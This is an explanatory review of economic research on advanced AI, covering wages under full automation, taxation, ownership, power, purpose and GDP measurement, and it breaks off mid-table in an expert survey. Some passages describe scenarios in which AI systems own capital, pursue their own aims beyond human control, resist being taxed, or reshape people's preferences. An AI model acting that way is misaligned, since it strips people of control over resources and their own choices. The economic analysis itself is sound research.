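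Early studies of scientists who use AI have had mixed results. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes a study of natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics narrowed by almost 5%. More productive scientists may adopt AI sooner, so AI may not have caused the whole difference in output. Another study found that AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, led biologists to do more research on proteins whose structures had been unknown.

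Bazzichi and colleagues offer a reason the effect might change as AI improves. In their model, AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, so firms at first attempt more radical inventions. But AI also helps their rivals, which makes risky breakthroughs less profitable. Under some conditions, once AI does enough of the research, firms turn back to smaller and safer improvements. Technical progress may still speed up, because the small improvements come more often, but in some of their simulations it slows.

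## What happens to wages if machines can do all valuable work?

As long as some essential work needs people, the people who can do it are scarce and firms have to pay them well. The bottlenecks that hold back growth therefore also support wages, and full automation would remove those bottlenecks. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell points out that almost every economic model predicts that full automation would greatly raise output and greatly reduce labour's share of income. Wages depend on both, so they could rise or fall. For example, if output grew tenfold while the labour share fell from 60% to 3%, workers as a group would earn half as much as before.

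### Why earlier automation raised wages

When machines took over work in the past, output rose, new kinds of jobs appeared, and labour stayed scarce because the machines still needed people to run them. Output in advanced countries has grown about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution, and wages have grown with it, according to Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024).

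Under full automation, output would still rise, but new jobs would no longer help workers. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only recombine small mental steps that people already perform. For example, a "prompt engineer", who writes instructions for AI systems, decides what result is needed, drafts a text, reads the answer and judges it. A machine that can do each of those steps can do the new job from the start.

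Labour would also stop being scarce. Korinek writes the production function of the industrial economy as

output = A × F(K, L),

and that of an economy with AGI and equally capable robots as

output = A × F(K, L + M).

A is technology, K is ordinary capital, L is human labour, and M is the machines that can replace human labour. Investment can increase M but not L. Suppose that human and machine labour together earn two thirds of income, and that machines able to do the work of nine people are added for every human worker. If the amount of equipment stays the same, there is a tenth as much of it per unit of labour, and wages fall by 54%. If equipment also grows tenfold, wages return to their original level.

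### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding numbers takes very little computing. Walking over uneven ground takes a lot, even though people find it easy. As computing improves, machines can do more complex tasks. If the human brain has finite abilities, there is a most complex task that people can do, and machines will eventually be able to do it. If the complexity of human tasks has no upper limit, or society reserves some tasks for people, some human work will always remain.

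Wages can collapse even while a few tasks still need a person. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, 100 workers, and machines that can do as much work as 900 people. When the machines can do 80 of the tasks, each of those tasks gets the work of about 11 people, while each of the 20 tasks left to people gets the work of only five. Human work is scarcer, so it pays better. When the machines can do 90 tasks, every task gets the work of ten people, and human work no longer pays more. Beyond this point, some people have to compete directly with machines for the same pay.

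The table applies Korinek and Suh's formulas to this example, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. Output and wages are both 1 when machines can do nothing.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% or more | 10 | 1 | 10% |

Automation at first raises wages because it makes the whole economy more productive. Later, wages fall because more workers compete for the remaining human tasks, and the productivity gain is too small to make up for this.

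The example keeps the number of machines fixed. If people invest in more machines, human work becomes relatively scarce again and wages recover, so the outcome depends on whether investment keeps up with automation. With the values in Korinek and Suh's paper, the long-run results are as follows.

| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
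| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

Faster automation is good for wages up to a rate of 9% a year. Above that, investment can't keep up. At 12%, wages grow for ever while the labour share tends to zero. The paper gives this share as one, but its formulas imply zero. The high growth rates reflect an assumption that machines produce half their own value every year, so they are not forecasts.

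In the paper's business-as-usual simulation, machines take on 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages both grow by about 2%. Two other simulations reach full automation, one after 20 years and the other after five. Wages rise at first but collapse before full automation, after about three years in the faster case. Output growth settles at 18% a year, and Korinek's research summary shows output reaching more than ten times its starting level within 20 years. In a fourth simulation, a burst of automation causes a similar collapse, but many complex tasks remain unautomated. After about nine years, investment has made labour scarce again and wages start to recover.

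The values in the paper imply that wages settle at roughly a third of their starting level. Trammell calls this calculation misguided. The data come from an economy in which machines and people are poor substitutes, so they don't show how productive a person would be relative to a machine if the two were perfect substitutes. Economists can fit a model to the same data and get a very different final wage. He adds that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the method. The simulations are therefore better evidence that wages can fall suddenly than of how far they would fall.

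### Restrepo's economy of computing power

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo examines where such an economy would end up. Restrepo assumes that some finite amount of computing can do any valuable work, including physical work through machines, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. Computing is still scarce at any moment, so firms have to choose where to use it.

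He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Output can't keep growing unless bottleneck work expands too or becomes infinitely valuable. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level without holding back growth or becoming extremely expensive. It may include crafts, hospitality, customer support and, he suggests, academic economics.

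Because the number of people is limited, if firms left one type of bottleneck work entirely to them, its output would eventually stop growing while everything else kept growing. Machines therefore end up doing all types of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

Leaving supplementary work aside, output becomes

output = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the supply of computing, H is the computing needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Suppose A is 1 and H is 10. When Q is also 10, output is 20 and workers earn half of it. When Q reaches 990, output is 1,000 and workers earn 1%. Their pay is 10 in both cases. The labour share thus tends to zero without any fall in wages, and output grows at the same rate as computing.

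If half of all workers stopped working when Q was 990, output would fall by only 0.5%. The title of Restrepo's chapter refers to this kind of human economic irrelevance, in which people still work and earn wages.

It may take a while before machines can do all valuable work. Restrepo cites a world computing capacity of 10^21 operations per second, and estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18. Even at the lower figure, existing computers match only about 100,000 brains, and capacity would have to double about 16 times to match eight billion.

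Each worker's wage in this economy is

wage = A × computing needed to replace the worker.

An employer would not pay more, because the machine would be cheaper. Supplementary jobs that firms leave to humans pay even less than this formula gives, since otherwise firms would automate them too. Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's argument as a reason why most human work won't disappear. Restrepo does say that much of today's work may never be worth automating, but he finds that wages for such work would not rise.

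Wages can grow more if AI also does scientific research, because better technology makes each unit of computing more productive. Suppose computing grows by 30% a year and ideas get harder to find as quickly as Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated. Restrepo's formulas then imply that output grows by 40% a year and production workers' wages by 10%, though the labour share still tends to zero.

### An illustrative wage

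Restrepo doesn't put a dollar figure on future wages. This illustration assumes that a chip performing 10^15 operations per second rents for $1 an hour, including electricity, and that replacing a worker takes as much computing as a human brain performs. The last column assumes that the rent falls to three cents an hour, which would take about ten years if it halved every two years.

| Operations per second to replace a worker | Chips needed | Highest hourly wage at $1 per chip | Highest hourly wage at 3 cents per chip |
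|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 10 | $10 | $0.30 |
| 10^17 | 100 | $100 | $3 |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | $1,000 | $30 |

The range is too wide for the calculation to predict anyone's pay. AI also doesn't have to imitate a brain. A pocket calculator does a clerk's arithmetic with a tiny fraction of the computing a brain uses, while other skills might need far more.

The wage of 30 cents also conflicts with Restrepo's assumptions, if it means the long-run wage of an average worker. Suppose an hour of human work produces $30 worth of goods, and ten chips could produce the same goods for 30 cents. Firms would bid up the rent on chips until the ten chips cost about $30. Trammell makes the same point about a robot that can do a person's job for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If that electricity can produce so much, its price should rise.

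But this reasoning works only if the chips or the electricity are all that firms need. If the goods also require land, raw materials or buildings, the owners of those may receive most of the $30.

### Could workers as a group end up worse off?

Restrepo argues that workers' total pay would be at least as high after AGI as before it. Suppose workers each produced and earned $50,000 a year before AGI. A representative group of them could still produce that much in a zone without AGI. If they earned less in the AGI economy, an employer could profit by hiring them to work in the zone, and competition among employers would push their pay back up.

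The argument depends on computing and human skill being the only scarce resources. Suppose instead that each worker in the zone produces $60,000 worth of goods using $10,000 worth of land and energy, which leaves $50,000 for wages. If AI companies bid up the prices of land and energy sixfold, nothing is left for wages. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails in this case. He replies that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the total of wages and income from land would still rise. Workers who own no land would not benefit from a rise in land income.

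Scarce resources could have only a mild effect on wages for a long time. If these resources earn 5% of income, and machines and all other capital grow a thousandfold with no improvement in technology, wages fall by about 29%. A 41% improvement in technology would offset the fall. Trammell considers this force weak today because so little income goes to natural resources. Korinek and Suh give minerals a 10% share and assume that automation is the only technical progress. In that version, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual.

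In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) expects scarcity to eventually outweigh technological progress, because technology can't improve for ever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In pre-industrial times, wages could not stay below subsistence because people would starve and labour would become scarcer. Machines need no food, so they could keep working at wages on which people can't live. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

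The argument from technology's limits supports his long-run prediction much better than the 20-year figure, because he accepts that technology is still far from those limits. For the near term, he relies more on the possibility that AI systems multiply faster than factories, railways and other equipment.

Wages could also fall because workers have less equipment. In one of Trammell's examples, investors can put capital into equipment for people or into production by machines alone. If machines working alone become more productive, investors move capital to them until both uses earn the same return. Suppose capital earns a third of income in production that uses people, and the return on machines working alone quadruples. Equipment per worker then falls to an eighth of its previous level, and wages halve. This result doesn't depend on land being scarce. Wages could still rise if the technology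 that helps people improved fast enough.

Restrepo's proof compares AGI with an economy that has no automation by computer, and this starting point also matters. In *Discussion*, their published comment on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider gains for workers "much less assured" when the starting point is today's partly automated economy. In the earlier example with 900 machine workers, full automation leaves wages at 1, the same as without machines, so Restrepo's claim holds. But that is 77% below the 4.3 that wages had reached when machines could do 70% of tasks.

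Wages could therefore fall below today's level without contradicting Restrepo's result, which shows only that competition from machines cannot on its own make workers as a group poorer than they would be if the machines didn't exist.

### Gradual and sudden losses

Even if workers gain as a group, many could lose heavily during the transition. In one of the two extreme paths Restrepo compares, computing is scarce, so firms automate gradually as they can afford more of it. People move between tasks, and total wages rise steadily, although some workers' pay falls for a time.

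If computing is plentiful but software can't yet do some tasks, automation comes in jumps. Suppose surgeons earn $200 an hour because nobody else can do an essential operation. As soon as a robot can do it, their pay falls to the cost of the computing that can replace them, perhaps $20. Other workers may earn more than ever until machines can do their tasks too.

Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two, because some tasks need much more computing than others. They also doubt that computing will keep getting cheaper as fast as it has. The annual improvement in ordinary processors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, though the chips used for AI kept improving for longer. If costs fall slowly, employers may keep people for decades in jobs that machines could technically do.

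Average pay could be misleading as machines take over more work. Edhan and Hellman show that close to full automation, total labour income can shrink while pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. If 100 jobs paying $50,000 become 20 jobs paying $80,000, average pay rises 60% but total pay falls 68%.

### Work that people want a person to do

Some customers may insist on a human. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where spectators pay to see athletes struggle and achieve. A motorcycle is faster than any runner but can't replace one in a marathon. Korinek adds religious ceremonies, childcare and therapy, though he expects demand for some of this human work to shrink as machines improve and people get used to them.

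Restrepo answers that enough computing could make up for the lack of a human touch. He asks whether a patient would insist on an ordinary therapist if an AI was as skilled as the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. A patient who wants to get well may find this persuasive, but it is less convincing for sport, where customers are paying partly to watch humans compete.

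If output grew tenfold and people spent 10% of their income on services that only humans could supply, workers would together earn as much as the whole economy produces today. Korinek and Suh likewise find that wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything, if society reserves enough "nostalgic" jobs for people. Thompson and colleagues point out that output could still grow without limit even if people kept some jobs, since machines would only need to do enough of the work.

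### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage

Economists often respond to fears about automation by saying that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. That is, there will always be some work that people give up less to do than machines would, even if machines are better at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith defends this idea in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 post that he republished with clarifications in 2026.

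In his example, an AI can use the same amount of computing to provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. A human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up the more valuable engineering work, so the human keeps the job even though the AI is five times better at it.

But the doctor's pay still depends on the value of computing. At first, an employer could pay her up to $200, the value of her appointment. The AI could do as much good with a fifth of the computing, but that fifth is worth $400 in engineering, so replacing her would lose money. Suppose companies then build so much computing that the same amount earns only $20 in its best use. A fifth of it now costs $4, so an employer would replace her if she asked for more than $4. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine, and hiring her still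 benefits both sides, but she can't live on $4 an appointment.

Korinek describes this as a worsening of people's terms of trade, meaning they get less and less for an hour of work. Horses also kept a comparative advantage after the engine arrived, yet their economic value collapsed. Restrepo adds that in trade theory, a very large country may produce both goods itself, and its costs then set the prices. In an economy with abundant computing, the machines would be like that large country, and people would be like a small one trading with it.

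Smith replies that the value of computing needn't fall, because AI makes society richer and rich people find more to spend money on. That could happen if, for example, AI keeps improving technology, as in Restrepo's version with automated research. But the high wages would then come from better technology and strong demand. Comparative advantage wouldn't explain them, since it exists at any wage.

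Smith says high wages are possible but not certain, and depend on limits that apply only to AI. A shortage of chips protects workers, but a shortage of energy or land doesn't, because people also need those for food, heating and housing. He therefore favours some limit on how much land and energy data centres can use. Barnett notes that if wages did fall below the cost of living, people could still live well on dividends, government payments or charity.

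## Do economists study the loss of income, power and purpose that could follow?

Few economists study human economic irrelevance as a question in its own right. Three of the sixteen chapters in the volume edited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues are about it. Restrepo's chapter covers work and wages. Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* examines how governments could raise money once people earn little from work, and Stevenson's *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* considers how people could find purpose. A fourth chapter, on central planning, comes close because it deals with who would hold power. Most of the others examine what very capable AI could mean for established topics such as competition, company organisation or scientific research.

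Stevenson (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Income, Employment, and Meaning*, discussed how people would spend their time if robots took their jobs. Since then, economists have built more models of income than of power or purpose, partly because tax theory already had the tools to model income.

### From taxing wages to taxing machines

Governments in rich countries depend heavily on taxing wages. If labour's share of income collapsed, they would lose revenue just as more people needed their help. Korinek and Lockwood divide the problem into two stages.

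In the first stage, machines take over production, but people still consume most of what the economy makes. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a government could raise by taxing labour, as a share of output:

maximum revenue = s / (1 + ε × s),

where s is labour's share of income and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when labour earns 60% of all income, but less than 10% when labour earns 10%. American governments collect about 25% of GDP in all taxes together. Once labour's share fell below about 29%, taxes on labour could no longer raise that much, even at a rate of 88%.

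In the model, taxes on consumption then become the best source of revenue, because they also reach people who live on their wealth. Someone with $1 million in shares and no job pays no tax on wages, but a 25% consumption tax reduces what those shares can buy by a fifth. The reduction is the same whether the owner spends the money this year or in twenty years, so unlike a tax on investment returns, the tax doesn't discourage saving.

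A government in an economy without paid work could in theory make everyone's consumption almost equal by taxing consumption very heavily and giving everyone the same payment, but people would evade a very high tax or make more things at home. Korinek and Lockwood therefore support a secondary role for taxes on capital. They also see more value in taxing monopoly profits and income from things in fixed supply, such as land or radio frequencies, because these taxes don't discourage production.

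The distinction between consumption and capital helps sort the many proposals for an "AI tax". A tax on a household's robot cleaning service falls on consumption and suits the first stage. A tax on the robots a factory buys would discourage investment, so Korinek and Lockwood mostly reserve it for the second stage.

In the second stage, AI systems own all the capital and use part of the output for their own aims. People buy so little of what the economy makes that a consumption tax raises almost nothing. The government instead takes a fixed fraction of the AI systems' resources each year and gives it to people, which Korinek and Lockwood compare to a harvest. In their simplest version, the best fraction equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4% a year.

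Suppose an AI system has capital worth $100 billion, which would grow by 20% a year after the system's own spending. A 4% tax at the end of each year gives people $4.8 billion in the first year, and the capital still grows by about 15% a year. A 10% tax gives them $12 billion in the first year but cuts growth to 8%, so after about 14 years the lower tax brings in more each year.

In the simplest version of the model, the right tax depends on human patience and not on how productive the AI is, a finding that Agrawal and colleagues highlight in their introduction to the volume. But Korinek and Lockwood note that if people are less willing to postpone consumption, the best rate rises with the AI's productivity, and is about 11% for an AI growing as in this example.

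Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, raises the more basic problem of why AI systems that were beyond human control would "allow" people to tax them. The model doesn't address this because it assumes that the government can collect any tax it levies.

Korinek and Lockwood also offer a reading in which people stay in control. The AI's owners could be a few people so rich that they hardly want to consume more and reinvest nearly everything. The question is then whether a government can tax these owners, and Weinzierl is fairly optimistic that it can. Most countries already tax capital, regardless of what tax theory recommends, and he thinks they do so partly to make the economic system seem legitimate to the public.

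### Spreading the ownership of machines

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, by Jakub Growiec, Klaus Prettner and Maciej Szkróbka, compares the main proposals for sharing the gains. In their model, production needs physical machines and thinking. When AI can do all the essential thinking and keeps improving, hardware such as chips and robots is the scarce input, and its share of income rises towards 100%.

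Their main result is that only policies that spread the ownership of this hardware, or the income from it, can lastingly reduce inequality. A government could give everyone a stake in the machines, a policy known as universal basic capital. It could also tax capital and pay everyone a basic income, provided the payment rises with capital income. If average income rose from $80,000 to $800,000, a fixed payment of $20,000 a year would fall from 25% of average income to 2.5%.

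Wealth in America is already much less equally distributed than income. On the Gini scale, where zero means perfect equality and one means that a single person has everything, income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75, and shares in listed companies above 0.9. Everyone has a brain to work with, but most people own few shares or none, so a shift of income from mental work to the owners of machines raises inequality even if nobody's ownership changes.

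Growiec and his co-authors assume that AI remains aligned with human interests. They also point out that inequality within a country is the same whether foreigners own the AI or the AI owns itself, because the income is out of reach in both cases. Foreigners could soon own the AI used in many countries. Agrawal and colleagues describe a "double harm" to workers in countries that import AI, who lose their jobs and also pay monopoly prices for the AI that replaced them. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton analyse this harm in their chapter.

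Workers' savings also help fund automation until it reaches what Edhan and Hellman call "breakaway", when the savings of machine owners are enough to fund it. Suppose automation needs $20 billion of investment a year. If the owners earn $40 billion and save 40% of it, they supply $16 billion, and workers' savings must supply the other $4 billion. If further automation raises the owners' income to $52 billion, they save $20.8 billion and no longer need the workers' money.

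Breakaway can happen even if total output falls slightly, because it depends on how much income goes to the owners. In the model, investors may also start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful, because they expect wages to fall. After breakaway, automation can continue even if workers are too poor to save anything. Workers would then have lost a source of influence as well as an income.

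### Could AI make central planning work?

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows which customers are loyal and which lorry is coming back half empty, and statistics don't capture much of this. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) examine how the argument changes if AI can collect and act on such knowledge.

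Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in a chain. Contracts can't specify every kind of effort, so people try harder when they own the assets that make their effort profitable. If a manager can't pass on what she knows about her neighbourhood's tastes, the chain does best when she owns her café, because headquarters couldn't use the ovens well without her knowledge.

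AI can turn much of that knowledge into data that headquarters can own. It can also process far more information than any human manager. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that when assets work better together, central ownership is sure to be more productive if

coordination gain > 1 + 3 × independence.

The coordination gain is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when one owner directs both cafés. Independence is the fraction of her effort's value that she could realise without headquarters. If that fraction is 20%, central ownership does better whenever the coordination gain is more than 1.6.

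Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. The early evidence they find is largely consistent with this, but comes from a period of ordinary information technology. They also warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power, and that people may have less reason to invest in their own skills.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the published comment on the chapter, Goldfarb points out that the same mechanism can work in reverse. A café chain's headquarters has its own knowledge, for example about marketing and supply. If AI gives that knowledge to the local manager, she may no longer need the chain. Goldfarb notes that 40% of American adults under 65 were already using generative AI by late 2024, so access to it was spreading quickly. He also doubts that a model of one firm can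 support broad conclusions about socialism and command economies.

His first objection is strong, because the chapter's result depends on which side's knowledge AI makes transferable. Wide use of AI is weaker evidence that power will spread, because millions of people can use a service while a few companies decide its price and what it will do.

Acemoglu (2023) defends Hayek on different grounds. He argues that people create new knowledge as they adapt to change, so even an all-powerful language model couldn't simply collect it. He adds that a planner may have enough information and still do terrible harm. Stalin used what he knew about Ukraine's harvests to take as much grain as he could. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model when central control is more productive, but not whether the people in control would use it to benefit anyone else.

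### Would governments still need people?

In a 2023 essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, Stephanie Bell and Anton Korinek argued that AI could endanger democracy through its effect on the economy, while most discussion of AI and democracy was about disinformation. Democracy and widely shared income support each other. AI could weaken workers' bargaining power. A strike by train drivers, for example, has force because it stops the trains, and it would have little effect if software could drive them. If workers lose bargaining power, income becomes more concentrated, and wealthy people gain political influence that they can use to block redistribution.

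*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher at Charles University in Prague, and five co-authors, extends this reasoning to society as a whole. It argues that firms serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and that states do so partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that treats its people badly enough risks losing revenue or having its army refuse to fire on a crowd. Votes and laws also protect people, but they work better when those in power have practical reasons to respect them.

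AI could remove these reasons one at a time, without any system seizing power or breaking a law. A firm that hands decisions to AI outcompetes one that doesn't, and a state that taxes data centres no longer depends on its workers' prosperity. Losses in one area can worsen losses in others. If AI companies become the main source of tax revenue, for instance, governments have a reason to favour them over voters. Kulveit and his co-authors think people could permanently lose control of their future this way.

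States that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test. Many of them are autocracies that tax their citizens lightly and give them little say in government. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government finds another source of money. Pensioners, too, keep their vote and their income after employers stop needing their work. Still, nobody has observed a state that didn't need people at all. Norway still needs workers and soldiers, and pensioners live among younger people who expect to grow old themselves.

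The argument lacks a formal model of how far people's influence falls as their work loses value. Influence could fall in step with wages, or hold up until the police and the army are automated too. Governments would have very different amounts of time to respond in these two cases.

### What economists' models hold fixed

In a separate essay, Kulveit argues that most economic models of a world after AGI are irrelevant or misleading. He accepts that the mathematics is usually right, but objects to what economists hold fixed, often without saying so.

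Property rights are his clearest example. Ownership is often just a database entry, and it matters only as long as a state is able and willing to enforce it. A model in which people live on dividends from AI companies therefore assumes that the government will still protect small shareholders when it no longer needs their work. It may also assume that firms and markets will keep their current form, even if AI systems can copy themselves or merge.

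Economists also usually take people's preferences as given and judge an economy by how well it satisfies those preferences. Kulveit compares people living with far more capable AI to five-year-olds living with their parents. Parents can change what a child wants by explaining, persuading or choosing what the child sees. If AI systems could do the same to adults, people might get everything they asked for and still be worse off.

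He also calculates that if a model's conclusion depends on ten uncertain assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, all ten hold in only 0.6% of cases. The figure is low because he treats the assumptions as independent and the conclusion as overturned if any one of them is wrong.

Economists' best reply is that many conclusions don't depend on the assumptions Kulveit lists. For instance, the prediction that labour's share of income would collapse doesn't depend on secure property rights or on whether AI systems have preferences. If property rights failed, people would lose their income from capital as well, but their work would be no more valuable. A simple model can isolate one effect, and a critic should then show which changed assumption reverses the result.

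Some economists have also begun to relax these assumptions. Korinek and Lockwood let AI systems own capital and spend it on their own aims, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig let the best pattern of ownership change with the technology. Kulveit names Korinek as the main example of an economist who avoids the mistakes he describes.

The reply is weaker for conclusions about policy. Universal basic capital protects people only if they can keep their shares, and a tax on AI helps them only if somebody can collect it. Korinek and Lockwood vary who owns the capital but still assume the government can tax. No economic model in the NBER volume lets human work, political power and property rights all change together, which is the situation *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

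Academic incentives may be part of the reason. One economist who responded to Kulveit's essay said that reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups and that papers on transformative AI are extremely hard to publish. That is one person's experience, and such work did find a respectable outlet in the NBER volume, but the volume's editors had invited the chapters.

### Purpose without paid work

Betsey Stevenson, a University of Michigan economist and former chief economist of the US Department of Labor, asks separately whether the extra income from AI would make people happier and whether they would find meaning without work. People often conflate these questions.

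She has a large body of data on happiness. Richer people report more satisfaction with their lives than poorer people in the same country, and average satisfaction is higher in richer countries. The correlation between countries' average life satisfaction and the logarithm of their income per person is about 0.8. On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage gains matter about equally, so going from $20,000 to $40,000 a year brings roughly the same gain in satisfaction as going from $200,000 to $400,000. AI's benefits would therefore do far more for happiness if many people shared them.

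Higher incomes can't be relied on to replace whatever meaning people now get from their jobs. In a Gallup survey of 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely than people in rich ones to say that their lives had an important purpose, though the difference disappears after researchers account for religion. In Japanese surveys, *ikigai*, a word for what makes life worth living, has a weak positive link with income and a much stronger one with volunteering and community life.

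Stevenson's closest historical comparison is housework. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners removed a lot of hard labour from the home, but expectations of cleanliness rose too, and American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework in 1965. Many felt the work no longer had much point, a discontent Betty Friedan called "the problem that has no name". Women later found other roles, and by the end of the century about 60% were in the labour force, up from less than a third.

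The comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because many of those women escaped the problem by taking paid jobs, which full automation would remove. Stevenson also describes men who lost steady manual work and then withdrew from family and community life, so losing a job can weaken the other sources of meaning she hopes people will turn to.

Retirement may be a better guide, because retired people have an income without a job. Stevenson cites a study in which low-income workers reported more purpose after they retired. But they had reached an age when nobody expected them to work. Their experience may not apply to a 25-year-old who has never had a job and sees no prospect of one.

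In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, Marinescu likewise treats income, happiness and meaning as related but distinct, and thinks AI could either undermine people's sense of purpose or help them find it.

The answer affects how governments should support people. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, everyone receives the same payment, whether or not they work. Weinzierl suspects that a large basic income would do little to help people adjust. He would prefer generous subsidies for work, including tasks that are unpaid today but mean a lot to the people doing them. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier research by Korinek and Megan Juelfs, who found that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work. These could be benefits to others, such as political stability, or to the workers, such as a structure for their day. Surveys of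 people who receive an income without working could test whether work has such benefits, but Stevenson's data don't measure this directly.

### Two islands

Ordinary statistics might not show a boom in an AI economy. In his 2021 review of Davidson's report, Korinek imagined two islands, one of humans and one of AIs. The humans sell the AIs oil and other simple goods in exchange for wonderful services, and the AIs' technology improves twofold every year.

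The humans measure GDP only on their own island. AI services are a small part of what they buy, while the AIs' demand for oil makes energy more expensive. If AI services are 2% of human spending and double in a year, they add about two percentage points to growth. If energy is 10% of spending and people have to use a tenth less, that subtracts one point. Human GDP therefore grows by about 1% while the AI economy nearly doubles.

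GDP counts a new data centre as investment, but it counts the electricity and maintenance that an AI system uses only as inputs to something else. If an AI system operates on an island that no human statistician visits, and its final product is more AI, the growth never appears in human accounts. Korinek called this one of his central scenarios and thought real human GDP might even decline.

The story leaves out what the humans earn from their oil. If its price keeps rising and they own the wells, they could become much richer than their GDP suggests, because real GDP measures how many barrels they produce, not how much each one buys. If a few people or the AIs own the wells, everyone else just pays more for energy. The outcome for most people depends on ownership, as it does in the models of redistribution.

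Korinek and Lockwood put part of this idea into equations in their second stage. Without a tax, the AI's capital could grow by 20% a year while human consumption stayed at zero. The NBER volume's chapter on economic statistics, by Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz, is mainly about benefits that GDP misses, such as free digital services. Korinek is concerned about almost the opposite, an enormous expansion of production that may do people little good.

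Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, proposes judging an economy by how far it improves people's lasting ability to live well, with GDP as only a partial signal. Her essay deliberately contains no equations and leaves the measurement to later research. Until a measure exists, a government that adopted her standard wouldn't know whether it was meeting that standard.

### Models, essays and data

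| Topic | Models | Data | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Several, on taxes, ownership and saving | Wages, wealth and tax revenue today | Whether a government could still collect the taxes |
| Power | One, on control within firms | Firm size and market concentration | A model of how states treat people they don't need |
| Purpose | Hardly any | Surveys of happiness and meaning, and historical cases | Evidence from societies where most people don't work |
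| Measurement | Parts of the two-island story | Ordinary national accounts | Accounts that separate human benefit from AI activity |

Income is the most developed of the four topics. The work on political power still consists only of essays, although a loss of power would undermine every policy in the models of income. The Project Liberty Institute lists another essay, by Athey and Scott Morton, in the second volume of *The Digitalist Papers*. There is plenty of data on purpose but almost no theory connecting it to an economy without work.

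Kulveit wrote that he would love to see more than five or ten economists working seriously on the world after AGI. His figure is an impression, and the conference alone had more authors than that. But it is probably close for economists who study what happens to people when the economy no longer needs them, and Korinek co-wrote much of their work.

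## How far had economists' views moved by late 2026?

Few economists study an economy that doesn't need human work, but since 2025 researchers have surveyed many more about what they expect from AI. Most of those surveyed think it will become far more capable within a few years, but few expect this to push growth much above its usual rate.

### Who answered the largest survey

The most detailed evidence comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Open Philanthropy paid for it, and Halperin and Trammell were among its fifteen authors.

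The organisers invited economists who work on AI, economists who study growth and technical change, and well-known figures such as Nobel laureates. They also invited staff of leading AI companies and AI policy researchers at American think tanks. They contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% finished the survey, which took eight hours on average and paid experts $100 an hour. The organisers kept the 69 economists and 52 AI experts who met their criteria. They also questioned 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

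Only two of the 69 economists came from the famous group. The respondents were also younger and more often European than the economists invited. The organisers corrected for this by giving some answers more weight, which changed the growth forecasts only modestly. But weighting can't correct for interest in the subject, and people who spend a working day on a survey about AI may take AI more seriously than those who ignore the invitation. The results are fairly good evidence of what economists who research AI and growth think, but weak evidence of the views of the profession's leading figures.

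### Three futures for 2030

Respondents gave probabilities to three descriptions of what AI could do by 2030. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person, but firms didn't have to be using AI for it yet.

| AI progress | Examples of what AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
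| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; driving a taxi anywhere a person can | 47.4% |
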